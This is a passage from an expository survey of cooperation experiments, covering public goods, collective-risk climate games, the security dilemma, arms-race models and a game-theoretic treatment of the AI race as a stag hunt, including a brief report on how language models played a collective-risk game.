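Fear had no significant effect in any group. Greed reduced cooperation only among people who played all eight games, perhaps because comparing games drew their attention to the temptation to defect. The size of the gain from mutual cooperation affected cooperation in all three groups, although it should not affect a purely selfish player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

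Fear may still be important despite these results. Gächter and colleagues measured it as a percentage of P, but a player who cares about points would look at P − S. When P rises from 200 to 400 and fear stays at 55% of P, the possible loss doubles from 110 points to 220. The games with a small gain from cooperation therefore also put twice as many points at risk, so part of the effect in the last row may be due to fear. The tests of fear alone were also relatively weak, raising the possible loss by 70 or 140 points, whereas the tests of greed raised the temptation by 200.

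The players also estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate. Among students facing the same payoffs, those who were 10 percentage points more confident were about 6 points more likely to cooperate. Greater greed reduced this confidence, as expected if people fear others' greed. But accounting for these beliefs removes only about a fifth of greed's effect on the students' cooperation. Most of the effect seems to come directly from the player's own temptation, at least for people who had several games to compare.

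### Separating willingness from expectations

In 2001 Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr devised a way to distinguish selfish players from distrustful ones by asking each player how much they would contribute for every amount the others might contribute.

*The role of beliefs, trust, and risk in contributions to a public good* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2011) used this method with groups of four. Each player had 20 points, and every point given to the group returned 0.4 points to each member, including the giver. Players first chose a single contribution. They then listed how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20.

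The experimenters randomly chose one member of each group and used that player's schedule to set his or her contribution. The other three contributed the single amount they had stated. Players therefore had a reason to answer every line of the schedule seriously, since any line could affect their earnings.

Players don't need trust to fill in the schedule, because each line gives the others' average contribution. Greed can still deter them from giving, because they lose 0.6 points for every point they give. A player who matches an average of 10 loses 6 points.

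Of the 132 players analysed, 58% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 20% gave nothing, however much others gave. About 11% increased their contributions as others gave more, but only up to a point, and then reduced them. The rest followed no clear pattern. Reassurance that others would contribute could therefore have raised contributions from more than half the players, but not from the fifth who always gave nothing.

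If conditional cooperators hold back because giving is risky, risk-averse people should give less. Kocher and colleagues measured risk aversion with a series of choices between lotteries and found no systematic relation to contributions. The reluctance to give to people who don't reciprocate therefore seems to be more than ordinary risk aversion.

Contributions usually fall when people play the game repeatedly, which looks like a loss of trust. In a 2010 study of 140 players, Fischbacher and Gächter tested this explanation by combining the schedules with repeated play. The schedules showed how much players were willing to give at each level of contributions by others, and in each of the ten rounds players also stated how much they expected others to give. The researchers could then tell whether a player gave less because they expected less from others or because they had wanted to give less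 than others all along.

They concluded that the decline came mainly from the second cause. Many conditional cooperators match other people's contributions only partly. If everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 10 points fall to 8, then 6.4, and to about 1.3 by the tenth round. Expectations fall too, but only because the players correctly predict each other's behaviour.

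A few free riders would cause a similar decline even if everyone else matched exactly. With one free rider and three players who each match the average contribution of the others, each matcher's contribution falls by a third every round. Kurzban et al. describe a third possibility, in which players who gave more than average cut back and the others stay where they are, so contributions can only fall towards zero.

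In all three cases, a little selfishness, or some reluctance to give more than others, eventually destroys the players' confidence in one another. By the tenth round they would distrust one another with good reason. Telling them to trust more would raise contributions only briefly before the same decline followed.

### Whether trust causes cooperation

In Balliet and Van Lange's meta-analysis, the average correlation between cooperating and expecting others to cooperate was 0.58. The correlation between cooperating and general trust, measured with statements such as "Most people are basically honest", was only 0.26. What people expect of their actual partners therefore predicts cooperation much better than how trusting they are in general.

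Expectations correlated more strongly with cooperation when the conflict was sharper. The average correlation was 0.65 in prisoner's dilemmas where (R − P)/(T − S) was 0.33, and 0.45 where it was 0.5. But this ratio does not distinguish greed from fear. If T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, raising T to 5 doubles greed and lowering S to 0 doubles fear, but either change lowers the ratio from one-third to one-quarter. Trust may predict cooperation better in some of these games because the players have more to fear.

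Kim, Putterman and Zhang, in *Trust, Beliefs and Cooperation*, tested whether trust produces cooperation by changing what people believed about their partners. Participants first played a trust game in both roles, sending money and returning it. The researchers then used those choices to sort them into five kinds of group for a public goods game. One kind was random, two separated people who had sent relatively large amounts from those who had sent relatively small amounts, and two did the same for amounts returned.

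Each participant decided how much to give in each group, knowing only what kind of group it was. Participants expected trusting and trustworthy people to contribute more, and gave more themselves in groups of such people. Their contributions depended more on what they thought the others would give than on what they thought the others expected of them.

Each participant made all five decisions, so the result can't be explained by cooperative people being more optimistic about others. Giving always cost the giver money in this game, so the result also shows that greater confidence can increase contributions even if greed remains. The size of the effect is less certain, because presenting five groups side by side may encourage people to treat them differently, just as playing eight games may have made Gächter and colleagues' participants more sensitive to greed.

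Yamagishi and colleagues argue that cooperation produces trust rather than the reverse. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoffs start at 30 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 10 for mutual cooperation (R), −10 for mutual defection (P) and −30 for cooperating with a defector (S). Before each round after the first, players can raise or lower their own stakes by 10% of these starting values. The stakes a player chooses therefore measure trust in the partner separately from the decision to cooperate or defect.

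Keeping the stakes low lets a player cooperate without much trust. In six studies, players cooperated more this way than in similar standard games, and in some studies they cooperated about 95% of the time. Trust grew after cooperation had begun. Distrust therefore need not prevent a first step if that step is small enough, as in Kydd's reassurance game. But lowering the stakes reduces the player's own fear and greed in the same proportion, so it isn't clear from the high rate of cooperation which had been the obstacle.

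### Confusion about the payoffs

All these interpretations assume that players understand the game, but Ledyard raises the possibility that many don't. People often contribute 40% to 60% of their money, and someone who didn't know what to do might also choose a number near the middle. In Kocher and colleagues' experiment, the players whose schedules followed no clear pattern gave an average of 10.07 out of 20 points.

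An experiment by Saijo and Yamaguchi, which Ledyard describes, gives stronger evidence. In one version, each unit given returned 0.7 units to the giver, and players gave 27% of their money on average. In another, each unit returned 1.43 units, so giving everything was best for both the individual and the group. Players still gave only 40%. Neither greed nor fear can explain why they kept the rest, because giving was profitable whatever the others did. Some players may have wanted to stay ahead of the others, but it is at least as plausible that they misunderstood the game.

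The economist James Andreoni tried to measure the confusion in 1995. He paid some players according to how their earnings ranked within the group, so one player could gain only at another's expense and contributions could not benefit the group. By comparing this version with the ordinary game, he estimated that about three-quarters of players cooperated, roughly half of them from confusion and half from kindness.

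In 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West applied the same objection to conditional cooperation. They had people play with computers, which could not benefit from anyone's generosity. The players still divided into conditional cooperators and free riders. Those who understood the game less well tended to contribute more, and the usual test questions did not guarantee that players understood it. If people contribute more when a computer does, then doing the same with other people is poor evidence that they care about fairness.

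Confusion doesn't fully explain these results. Players who chose at random would not have given so much more under forced payment than with a refund. Kim and colleagues also found that people who returned more money in the trust game were more likely to be conditional cooperators or altruists in the public goods game. Someone who returns money can easily see that it is a sacrifice, so at least some conditional cooperation probably reflects a real willingness to reciprocate.

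Learning also does not fully explain the usual decline in contributions. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni, players had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Average contributions fell from 24.1 tokens to 5.8 in fixed groups, but only from 25.4 to 12.2 among players who changed groups every round. Andreoni saw no reason why players who changed groups should learn more slowly. Ledyard replies that they might, because changing partners makes it harder for players to work out the effects of their own choices.

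Confusion about the payoffs can also look like distrust. A player who wrongly believes that giving is profitable as long as others give will treat a prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt. Reassurance will increase that player's contribution only until the player understands the payoffs. If many conditional cooperators are confused in this way, laboratory games exaggerate how far trust can sustain individually unprofitable contributions.

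### From players to governments

Governments have staff to calculate their payoffs, so they should be less prone to this confusion. They also act on behalf of others. A student who matches a contribution of 10 points gives up 6 of their own points for fairness, while a government that matched $10 billion on the same terms would give up $6 billion of its citizens' money. Gächter and colleagues cite studies suggesting that larger stakes don't change how people play such games, but those studies didn't involve sums this large or decisions made for millions of people.

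Games between groups resemble relations between states somewhat more than games between individuals do. Balliet and Van Lange found an average correlation of 0.43 between expectations and cooperation in games between groups, compared with 0.60 in games between individuals. One suggested reason is that groups are more concerned with competing. Expectations still mattered, but the small groups in these experiments, unlike states, had no voters, ministries or long-standing disputes.

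Differences in wealth can also make cooperation harder. In two experiments by Suleiman and Rapoport that Ledyard describes, groups of five had 25 units of money in total. When each player had 5 units, 85% of groups reached a target of 10 and 39% reached a target of 20. When players had between 3 and 7 units, 80% still reached the lower target but only 12% reached the higher one. Players gave 73% of their money towards the higher target when they had equal amounts and 60% when they didn't. The higher target left little room for anyone to give less than expected, and governments differ far more in wealth than these players did.

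## Experiments with a simulated catastrophe

Most of the games above reward players for cooperating. In the collective-risk game, players risk losing money they already hold, so it tests more directly whether danger makes people cooperate.

### Three levels of risk

Milinski and colleagues published the first results in 2008, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Thirty groups of six students played, ten at each of three levels of risk. A group that reached the €120 target also paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 study that repeated the version with a 90% risk. Players therefore had some reason to give besides protecting their own money.

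| Risk if the target is missed | Groups that reached it | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |

Success rose with the danger, as it should. Only the failures at 90% clearly cost the players money, as the last two columns show.

Those five groups narrowly missed the target. A collapse of confidence does not easily explain this, because players who were sure the group would fail should have stopped paying much earlier. Six players can together contribute up to €24 in the last round, so a group that finished a few euros short could usually have made up the difference.

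Suppose the account holds €112 before the last round, which leaves each player with about €21. Two payments of €4 would save everyone. If the others have no chance of managing alone, a selfish player should pay €4 even if it has only a 3% chance of being decisive. But a player who sees an 80% chance that the others will manage alone, and a 20% chance that the €4 is decisive, expects €17.49 from keeping the money and €17.33 from paying. So a group can narrowly miss the target because its members trust each other too much to pay the last few euros themselves. Contributions alone can't show how often that happened, because a player who hoped to exploit the others would also have kept the money.

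### Unequal players and non-binding pledges

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game at a 50% risk with 240 students. A computer made everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In half the 40 groups, it took €2 a round from each player, leaving everyone with €34. In the other half, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving "poor" players with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. Every group then had €36 in the account and seven rounds to contribute the remaining €84.

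Half of the groups in each condition could also announce how much they planned to give, once after the third round and again after the seventh. These pledges were not binding.

| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Even without pledges, equal groups did better than Milinski's had at the same risk. The forced early payments may explain this, because that money was gone whether or not a player contributed more. A player with €34 who pays another €14 keeps €20 if the group succeeds and expects €10 if it fails, while one who pays nothing more expects €17. A self-interested player therefore needs to be 70% confident that the group will succeed before paying, compared with 100% in Milinski's game.

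Inequality turns this into a dispute over who should pay. Each row of the following table shows one way to raise the missing €84, and the required confidence is calculated assuming that the group will fail if the player gives nothing.

| Each rich player pays | Each poor player pays | Required confidence, rich | Required confidence, poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| €14 | €14 | 54% | 100% |
| €16 | €12 | 67% | 75% |
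| €20 | €8 | 100% | 40% |

Even when success is certain, a poor player gains nothing on average if everyone pays the same from the fourth round on, and a rich player gains nothing on average if the rich make up the whole difference. Successful groups nevertheless came close to the last row, with rich and poor each contributing about €20 over the whole game. A rich player who cared only about expected earnings would have had no reason to accept that, so the rich players in these groups either disliked risk or thought it fair to pay more.

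The players' answers after the game suggest that fairness mattered to them, although the result may have influenced what they said. In successful groups, 75% of rich players agreed that the rich should contribute more, compared with 53% in failing groups. Among poor players, 90% agreed.

Pledges leave the payoffs unchanged, so they are a fairly clean test of players' confidence in one another. If only greed had stopped players from giving, an unenforceable announcement shouldn't have helped. Over the last three rounds, groups with equal players pledged an average of €29.60 and gave €30, and groups with unequal players pledged €32.60 and gave €31.80. Tavoni and colleagues call the improvement in success dramatic, but with ten groups per condition it could still be due to chance. Pledging may also have made players feel obliged to give, apart from any effect on what others expected of them.

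### Where failing groups went wrong

Successful and failing groups already differed in the fourth round, when players first chose for themselves. Members of groups that later succeeded gave €1.92 on average, while members of groups that later failed gave €1.25. In the groups without pledges, nobody had yet seen anyone else make a free choice, so disappointment with the others can't have been the original cause. Some players either doubted the others from the start or were already unwilling to pay.

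The rich players' first moves mattered a lot. In the fourth round, they gave €3.17 each in unequal groups that succeeded, compared with €2.06 in those that failed. Over the fourth to sixth rounds, they gave €9.83 each, compared with €6.67.

By the end, rich players in the failing groups had contributed €12.83 each. Poor players had contributed €18.17, but the computer had taken €12 of that. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor would not make up for the inaction of the rich.

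The payoffs suggest that this refusal had little to do with distrust. If the rich give €12.83 each, the poor must give €15.17 each to reach the target, which leaves them €12.83. A poor player who gives nothing and accepts the 50% risk keeps €14 on average. So even a poor player certain that everyone else would pay had no selfish reason to contribute. The figures are consistent with a group failing because the rich offered too little, which more trust would not have fixed, though they are averages and the rich may have given less because they saw the poor holding back.

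People in the failing groups did contribute. In the unequal groups, members voluntarily paid an average of €9.50 each towards a target they never reached, which was worse for them than paying nothing and taking the risk.

### When the threshold is known

In Tavoni's experiment, every group knew the target. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared groups that knew it with groups that did not. Both kinds of group played the game described earlier, in which ten players buy cheap and expensive chips and each loses about €15 if the group buys too few. The 400 participants, again students in Magdeburg, played five practice rounds with changing partners. Then each proposed a total for the group, pledged a personal contribution, and made one real decision.

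In two treatments, the threshold was fixed at 150 chips. In the other two, it was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel determined it after everyone had paid. The size of the loss was uncertain in one treatment of each kind.

| What players knew | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
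|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss did not reduce cooperation. When the threshold was uncertain, however, players proposed more than when it was known but gave about half as much. Of the 20 groups facing an uncertain threshold, 16 did not reach 100 chips, the lowest possible threshold, and the other four still faced at least an 80% risk of catastrophe.

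Groups that knew the threshold did much better than Milinski's had at a 90% risk, even though players needed more confidence to justify contributing. A player who buys a full share pays a net €5.25 to prevent a loss of €15, so they need 35% confidence, compared with 11% in Milinski's game. The most likely reasons for the difference are practice and the chance to exchange pledges. That would support Barrett's view that governments, which can talk to each other, should manage to avoid a known threshold.

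Each of the two groups that failed did so because one player contributed far less than pledged. These two players' motives are unclear, because they lost €15 along with everybody else. About a third of the players in these treatments said they chose their contribution to cover possible shortfalls. The two might have counted on such caution and hoped the group would succeed even if they gave less.

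### What players said about trust

Barrett and Dannenberg also asked the players about trust after the game. The table adds together those who answered "very much" and "somewhat".

| | Threshold known, loss known | Threshold known, loss uncertain | Threshold uncertain, loss known | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts people in general | 85% | 89% | 81% | 82% |
| Trusted the others to keep their pledges | 90% | 91% | 33% | 35% |

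Equally trusting people had very different levels of confidence in their partners. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that players who knew the threshold were more confident because they could see that everyone else had a strong incentive to keep their word. This confidence, which Yamagishi would call assurance, came from the payoffs and disappeared when they changed.

The players answered after seeing what everyone had contributed, so some of the distrust was probably hindsight, but it was accurate. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least as much as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, 82% in one treatment and 75% in the other gave less than they had pledged. Most players in those two treatments said they had used their pledge to encourage others to contribute.

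Nobody gave distrust as the reason for their contribution when the threshold was known. When it was uncertain, about 30% of players mentioned distrust or resignation and about a quarter mentioned their own payoff. An expensive chip cost €1 and returned €0.20 to its buyer, so a selfish player would have refused it however reliable the others were. The distrust therefore seems to have been mostly a correct prediction of other people's self-interest, and the players' answers alone may exaggerate its importance as a separate obstacle. Reassurance could have increased contributions only from players who were willing to lose money as long as others did too.

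More than a third of participants in each of these treatments accepted a net loss of €0.50 by buying exactly ten chips, the number available at the lower price.

### How precise a warning must be

If an uncertain threshold destroys cooperation, better information about the threshold might restore it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a 2014 experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg repeated their game with narrower ranges for the threshold.

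If the range is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip bought within it lowers the risk by 1/*w*. With a loss of €15, the chip is worth 15/*w* euros to its buyer, plus the usual €0.05, so it repays its €1 price if *w* is below about 16.

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
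| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if decisive | 80% |

Cooperation returned at the point where contributing an additional chip became worth its cost. Given their contributions, the 145–155 groups had an average 75% chance of avoiding the loss. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 had not restored cooperation, even though it removed four-fifths of the uncertainty. Research that narrows the uncertainty about a real threshold could likewise fail to improve cooperation until the range is small enough to make extra contributions worthwhile. How small depends on the costs and losses involved.

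A real warning would arrive after years of uncertainty, when countries might already have stopped expecting each other to cooperate. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of such a late warning with 240 people at an Australian university, in 40 groups of six. The groups played Milinski's game in dollars and with non-binding pledges, but a group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money instead of risking all of it. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, two-thirds of the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

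| What groups knew by the end | Average total | Groups that gave $120 or more | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240, no warning | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| $84–156 after a wide warning | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| $108–132 after a narrow warning | $124 | 70% | 61% |

Only the narrow warning clearly raised contributions. The chance of safety rose from 42% to 61%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, but groups responded more strongly than this difference suggests. A total of $101 gives a 42% chance of success when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. The narrow warning put the threshold at $108 or more, so groups that ignored it and still contributed $101 would have had no chance of success.

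Groups needed $132, or $22 from each player, to be completely safe. Only 20% of the groups that received the narrow warning gave that much. Most proposed and contributed about $120, which left an even chance of disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues consider this worrying because another $2 from each player would have removed the risk.

Self-interest can explain the groups' average total of $124, which is almost exactly what the model predicts. In the model, selfish players in this treatment stop at a total of about $125, because beyond that point another dollar returns less than a dollar to the giver, although it brings the group several dollars. Contributions toward the first $108 are useless unless others contribute too, so players' confidence in one another matters up to that point. Withholding the last few dollars is ordinary free riding, which continued even after a precise warning had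 solved the problem of confidence.

Selfish calculation is much less accurate for the groups that had no warning, predicting a total of about $11 when they gave nine times that. Hurlstone and colleagues also report that people contribute more when there is an uncertain threshold than when there is none, so a vague danger has some effect. That effect was much stronger here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where uncertainty almost guaranteed disaster. Playing over ten rounds may have helped, because players could see others contributing. The range of possible thresholds also started at $0, so contributions reduced the risk from the first dollar, whereas the first 100 chips in the other game did not reduce it.

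A warning could also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) tested such a warning with 750 participants in groups of five. Each participant had 40 tokens. Groups that had expected a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens learned halfway through that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

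Contributions rose sharply after both warnings, ending well above those of unwarned groups and about level with those of groups that had expected a threshold between 100 and 200 from the start. The warnings therefore made groups more likely to reach the threshold they had originally expected, but their contributions might still have fallen short of the one they actually faced.

Timing may have mattered as much as willingness to contribute. In the model, a group that cooperates fully against the original threshold contributes about 60 tokens in the first half, and actual contributions were consistent with that. To be safe from a threshold of up to 155, the group must then add 95 tokens, and the rules allow at most 100 in five rounds. If one player gives 2 tokens a round while everyone else gives 4, the group adds only 90. A warning this late makes the danger clearer, but it also means each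 player needs more confidence in the others, because one player's partial contributions can leave the group short.

The larger experiment also qualifies the earlier results. Groups facing a threshold between 50 and 150 did not give significantly less than groups that knew it was 100. They were still less safe, because 100 tokens guaranteed success when the threshold was known but gave only an even chance when it was uncertain. Uncertainty reduced contributions only when the threshold averaged 150, which required players to give up three-quarters of their tokens. It may be most harmful when preventing catastrophe requires large contributions.

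### Why danger is not enough

Players in these experiments face a large and fairly likely loss, whereas global catastrophes are severe but unlikely in any given year. When Bilancini and colleagues (2024) added the threat of rare, severe events to a public goods game, cooperation stayed about the same. Similarly, all of Milinski's groups failed when the risk was 10%. Severity makes prevention more valuable, but a low probability can cancel that effect when players weigh their own interests.

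Some people also free ride even when the danger is high. Milinski and Innocenti identified about 40% of participants as persistent free riders. In a group of six with two free riders, the other four have to pay €30 each to reach €120. At a 90% risk, that is still worthwhile for a selfish player if it saves the group. With three free riders, the others would have to hand over all their money. If 40% of all players gave nothing, about 54% of randomly formed groups would contain no more than two free riders, which is close to the half that succeeded at that risk in 2008.

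The match is probably a coincidence. Groups with three or more complete free riders should have missed the target by a wide margin, but Milinski's failing groups came close. Persistent free riders probably contribute too little rather than nothing. Still, the calculation shows that a success rate of one half is not by itself evidence of distrust, because free riders could produce it in groups whose other members trusted each other completely.

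Communication appears to work by encouraging cooperative players. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a game in which groups, including culturally mixed ones, did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Genuine free riders ignored these messages. The improvement came from cooperative players, who kept contributing for longer when their group had fallen behind. Communication therefore made them less discouraged by other people's free riding.

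In one group-extinction experiment, by contrast, competition between groups drove average contributions to 92% of what players could give. Suppose two groups of four play the public goods game described earlier, in which each player has 20 points and each point contributed returns half a point to each member of the group. The group with the lower total then loses everything, and a coin toss decides ties. If every player in both groups gives 10 points, each holds 30 but has an even chance of losing them, so the expected value is 15. A player who gives one more point ensures the group's survival and keeps 29.5. The same reasoning applies at every level until everyone has given everything.

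If a coin toss threatened both groups regardless of their contributions, a player who gave an extra point would lose half a point without improving anyone's chance of survival. The prospect of extinction is equally frightening with the coin toss and with competition, but only competition makes each player's contribution likely to decide whether the group survives. This mechanism has no direct counterpart in a global catastrophe, because there is no rival group to outlast.

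Language models can reach the target without responding to the danger. Huynh and colleagues tested five models, having six copies of each play Milinski's game together. Four of the five paid about €20 per player at every positive level of risk. A strong dislike of risk could explain those payments, but not why four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying brought no benefit. GPT-5.6 Luna was the exception at zero risk, but it paid the same at 10% as at 90%. When asked which strategy paid more at a given risk, three models usually answered correctly, but they then contributed the same amount anyway. Every model still contributed when its five partners were scripted to give nothing, and two continued after the target had become unreachable. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, because nearly every copy paid exactly €2 a round. Only 11 of 30 groups succeeded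 when one of the six was replaced with a copy of Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped paying in the last round. Success among copies of one model is therefore not evidence of trust or of a response to danger, since a habit of paying an equal share produces the same result.

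## Races in which the contribution is restraint

A player who pays into a common fund can lose only the payment. In the collective-risk game at a 90% risk, someone who gives €20 to a group that fails is on average only €2 worse off than someone who gave nothing. Governments also protect one another by holding back, for example by not building a weapon or not striking first. A government may sacrifice nothing by the restraint itself, but a rival that doesn't hold back can use its advantage against it. Fear (P − S) can therefore be far larger than anything the government gave up.

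Restraint also has to last, unlike a payment, which is finished once a government has made it. A promise not to build something binds only until a new leader or a new opportunity comes along.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A person can put bars on their windows without alarming the neighbors, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open was also large enough to raid any other country's coast. Two states can therefore arm against each other even if both would be content to leave things as they are.

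A British army memo of 1903 shows how planners can overlook mutual restraint. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo's author, W. G. Nicholson, reasoned that Britain would gain an advantage if it built alone, would be much worse off if Russia built alone, and would merely have wasted money if both built. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Without a value for that outcome, nobody could tell whether the two empires were in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

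Jervis thinks the harm from being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve without a meal today may chase the hare even if he trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Suppose that cooperating with a peaceful rival is worth 1 unit more than exploiting it. A state that would lose 1 unit by being caught unprepared needs to be 50% confident that its rival will cooperate, while one that would lose 9 units needs to be 90% confident.

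The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was partly about how dangerous it would be to fall behind the Soviet Union. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe. The two camps could therefore have disagreed about the bomb even if they had agreed on how likely the Soviet Union was to hold back.

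Leaders can overestimate or underestimate the other side's hostility. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested to the Senate that only a guilty country would feel threatened by NATO, overlooking the possibility that a peaceful country might be afraid. In the 1930s British leaders made the opposite mistake and treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

### Arming against the worst case

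It seems obvious that distrust makes an arms race worse. In the guns-versus-butter model of Hargreaves Heap and Seven, it makes the race milder. Each of two players has 100 units to divide between arms and production. They then share all the butter they have produced in proportion to their arms. A player with *g* units of arms, facing a rival with *h*, receives

*g*/(*g* + *h*) × (200 − *g* − *h*)

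If neither player arms, they split the butter equally.

| | Arms of each | Butter for each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 0 | 100 |
| Both assume the worst | 41 | 59 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50 | 50 |

A player who assumes the worst expects the rival to put all 100 units into arms. Against such a rival, extra arms do little to increase the player's share. Going from 41 units of arms to 50 lowers the player's butter from 17.2 to 16.7, whereas against a rival with 50 units of arms, the same increase raises it from 49.1 to 50. A player who expects a fully armed rival therefore arms less than one who correctly expects a moderately armed one.

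The result depends on the assumption that the players divide the butter in proportion to their arms. If the better-armed side took everything, a player with 41 units would get nothing against a rival with 100. As in the security game, the advantage also lasts only while both players are wrong about each other. A player who discovered that the rival had only 41 units would do best to raise its own arms to almost 50.

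More trust would not lead these players to disarm. A player certain that the rival had no arms could buy one unit of arms and take all 199 units of butter, instead of the 100 it would have if both disarmed. Greed is the obstacle, although assuming the worst restrains it a little.

### A few powerful actors or a great many weak ones

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) distinguishes two ways ordinary incentives could lead to disaster. In "safe first strike", a few powerful actors can each devastate civilisation and have a reason to do so. In "worse global warming", a great many actors each do slight damage that is devastating in total.

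To illustrate a safe first strike, Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, one explosion could destroy many missiles on the ground, and nobody could detect a launch. Whoever struck first would destroy the other side and might survive almost unharmed. In a crisis, each government would have a reason to strike simply because the other had one. In the real Cold War, both superpowers had fairly secure means of retaliation by the mid-1960s, which made waiting much safer.

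Bostrom thinks a nuclear first strike has been attractive mainly because it removes the fear of suffering one. But he also imagines a world in which conquest brings large economic gains. In that world, a government might attack a rival it knew to be peaceful, so reassurance would no longer be enough to prevent an attack.

In "worse global warming", by contrast, other people's emissions harm a driver who gives up a car no more than they harm one who keeps it. Like the citizen deciding whether to donate a dollar, the driver would make the whole sacrifice and get almost none of the benefit, so self-interest is the binding constraint.

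Another of Bostrom's examples concerns a technology that endangers its own builder. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had shown a 1% chance of ending all life on Earth, and ten more years of study could have settled the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they might have doubted that Hitler would wait, and gone ahead.

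### When an AI race is a stag hunt

Many people fear something similar from superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. Its builders might lose control of it, but a government that refuses to build it might lose to one that succeeds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this race, often called a prisoner's dilemma, is not one if the danger is large enough.

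In the essay's model, two sides each decide whether to build an AI. If neither does, both get 0. A side that wins the race with an AI it can control gets *W*, and the loser gets *L*, which is negative. With probability *p*, the winner loses control and both sides get *D*, the value of a catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

A side that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*. Holding back is better if this is below 0, which is the case when

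*p* > *W*/(*W* − *D*)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that point and a stag hunt above it. With *W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *D* = −9, the threshold is 10%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Both hold back | Only this side builds | Only the rival builds | Both build | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
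| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −0.9 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0 | −4 | −5 | −4.5 | 0.11 |

As in the collective-risk game, greater danger reduces the trust a selfish actor needs to cooperate. Assuming the worst has a different effect here than in the guns-versus-butter model. A player who follows maximin builds at every level of risk in the table, because holding back always has a lower worst-case payoff than building.

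Katzke and Futerman (2025) also conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They start from the beliefs that might lead the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. The same beliefs imply that a race could provoke a war between great powers, end in a loss of control, or undermine liberal democracy. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

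The essay concludes that an agreement is feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, for anyone who takes the danger as seriously as several heads of AI companies say they do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because mutual restraint is a very fragile equilibrium when the risk is just above the crossover. At a 12% risk, a side still needs 81% confidence that its rival will show restraint.

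The essay also correctly notes that the crossover doesn't depend on *L*, so a fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But *L* greatly affects how much trust the sides need. At a 20% risk, required confidence rises from 44% to 71% if losing is worth −5, and to 80% if it is worth −9, which is as bad as the catastrophe. A government that regards its rival's victory as the end of everything it values may race even when the game is technically a stag hunt.

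### Breakout, disagreement and the value of winning

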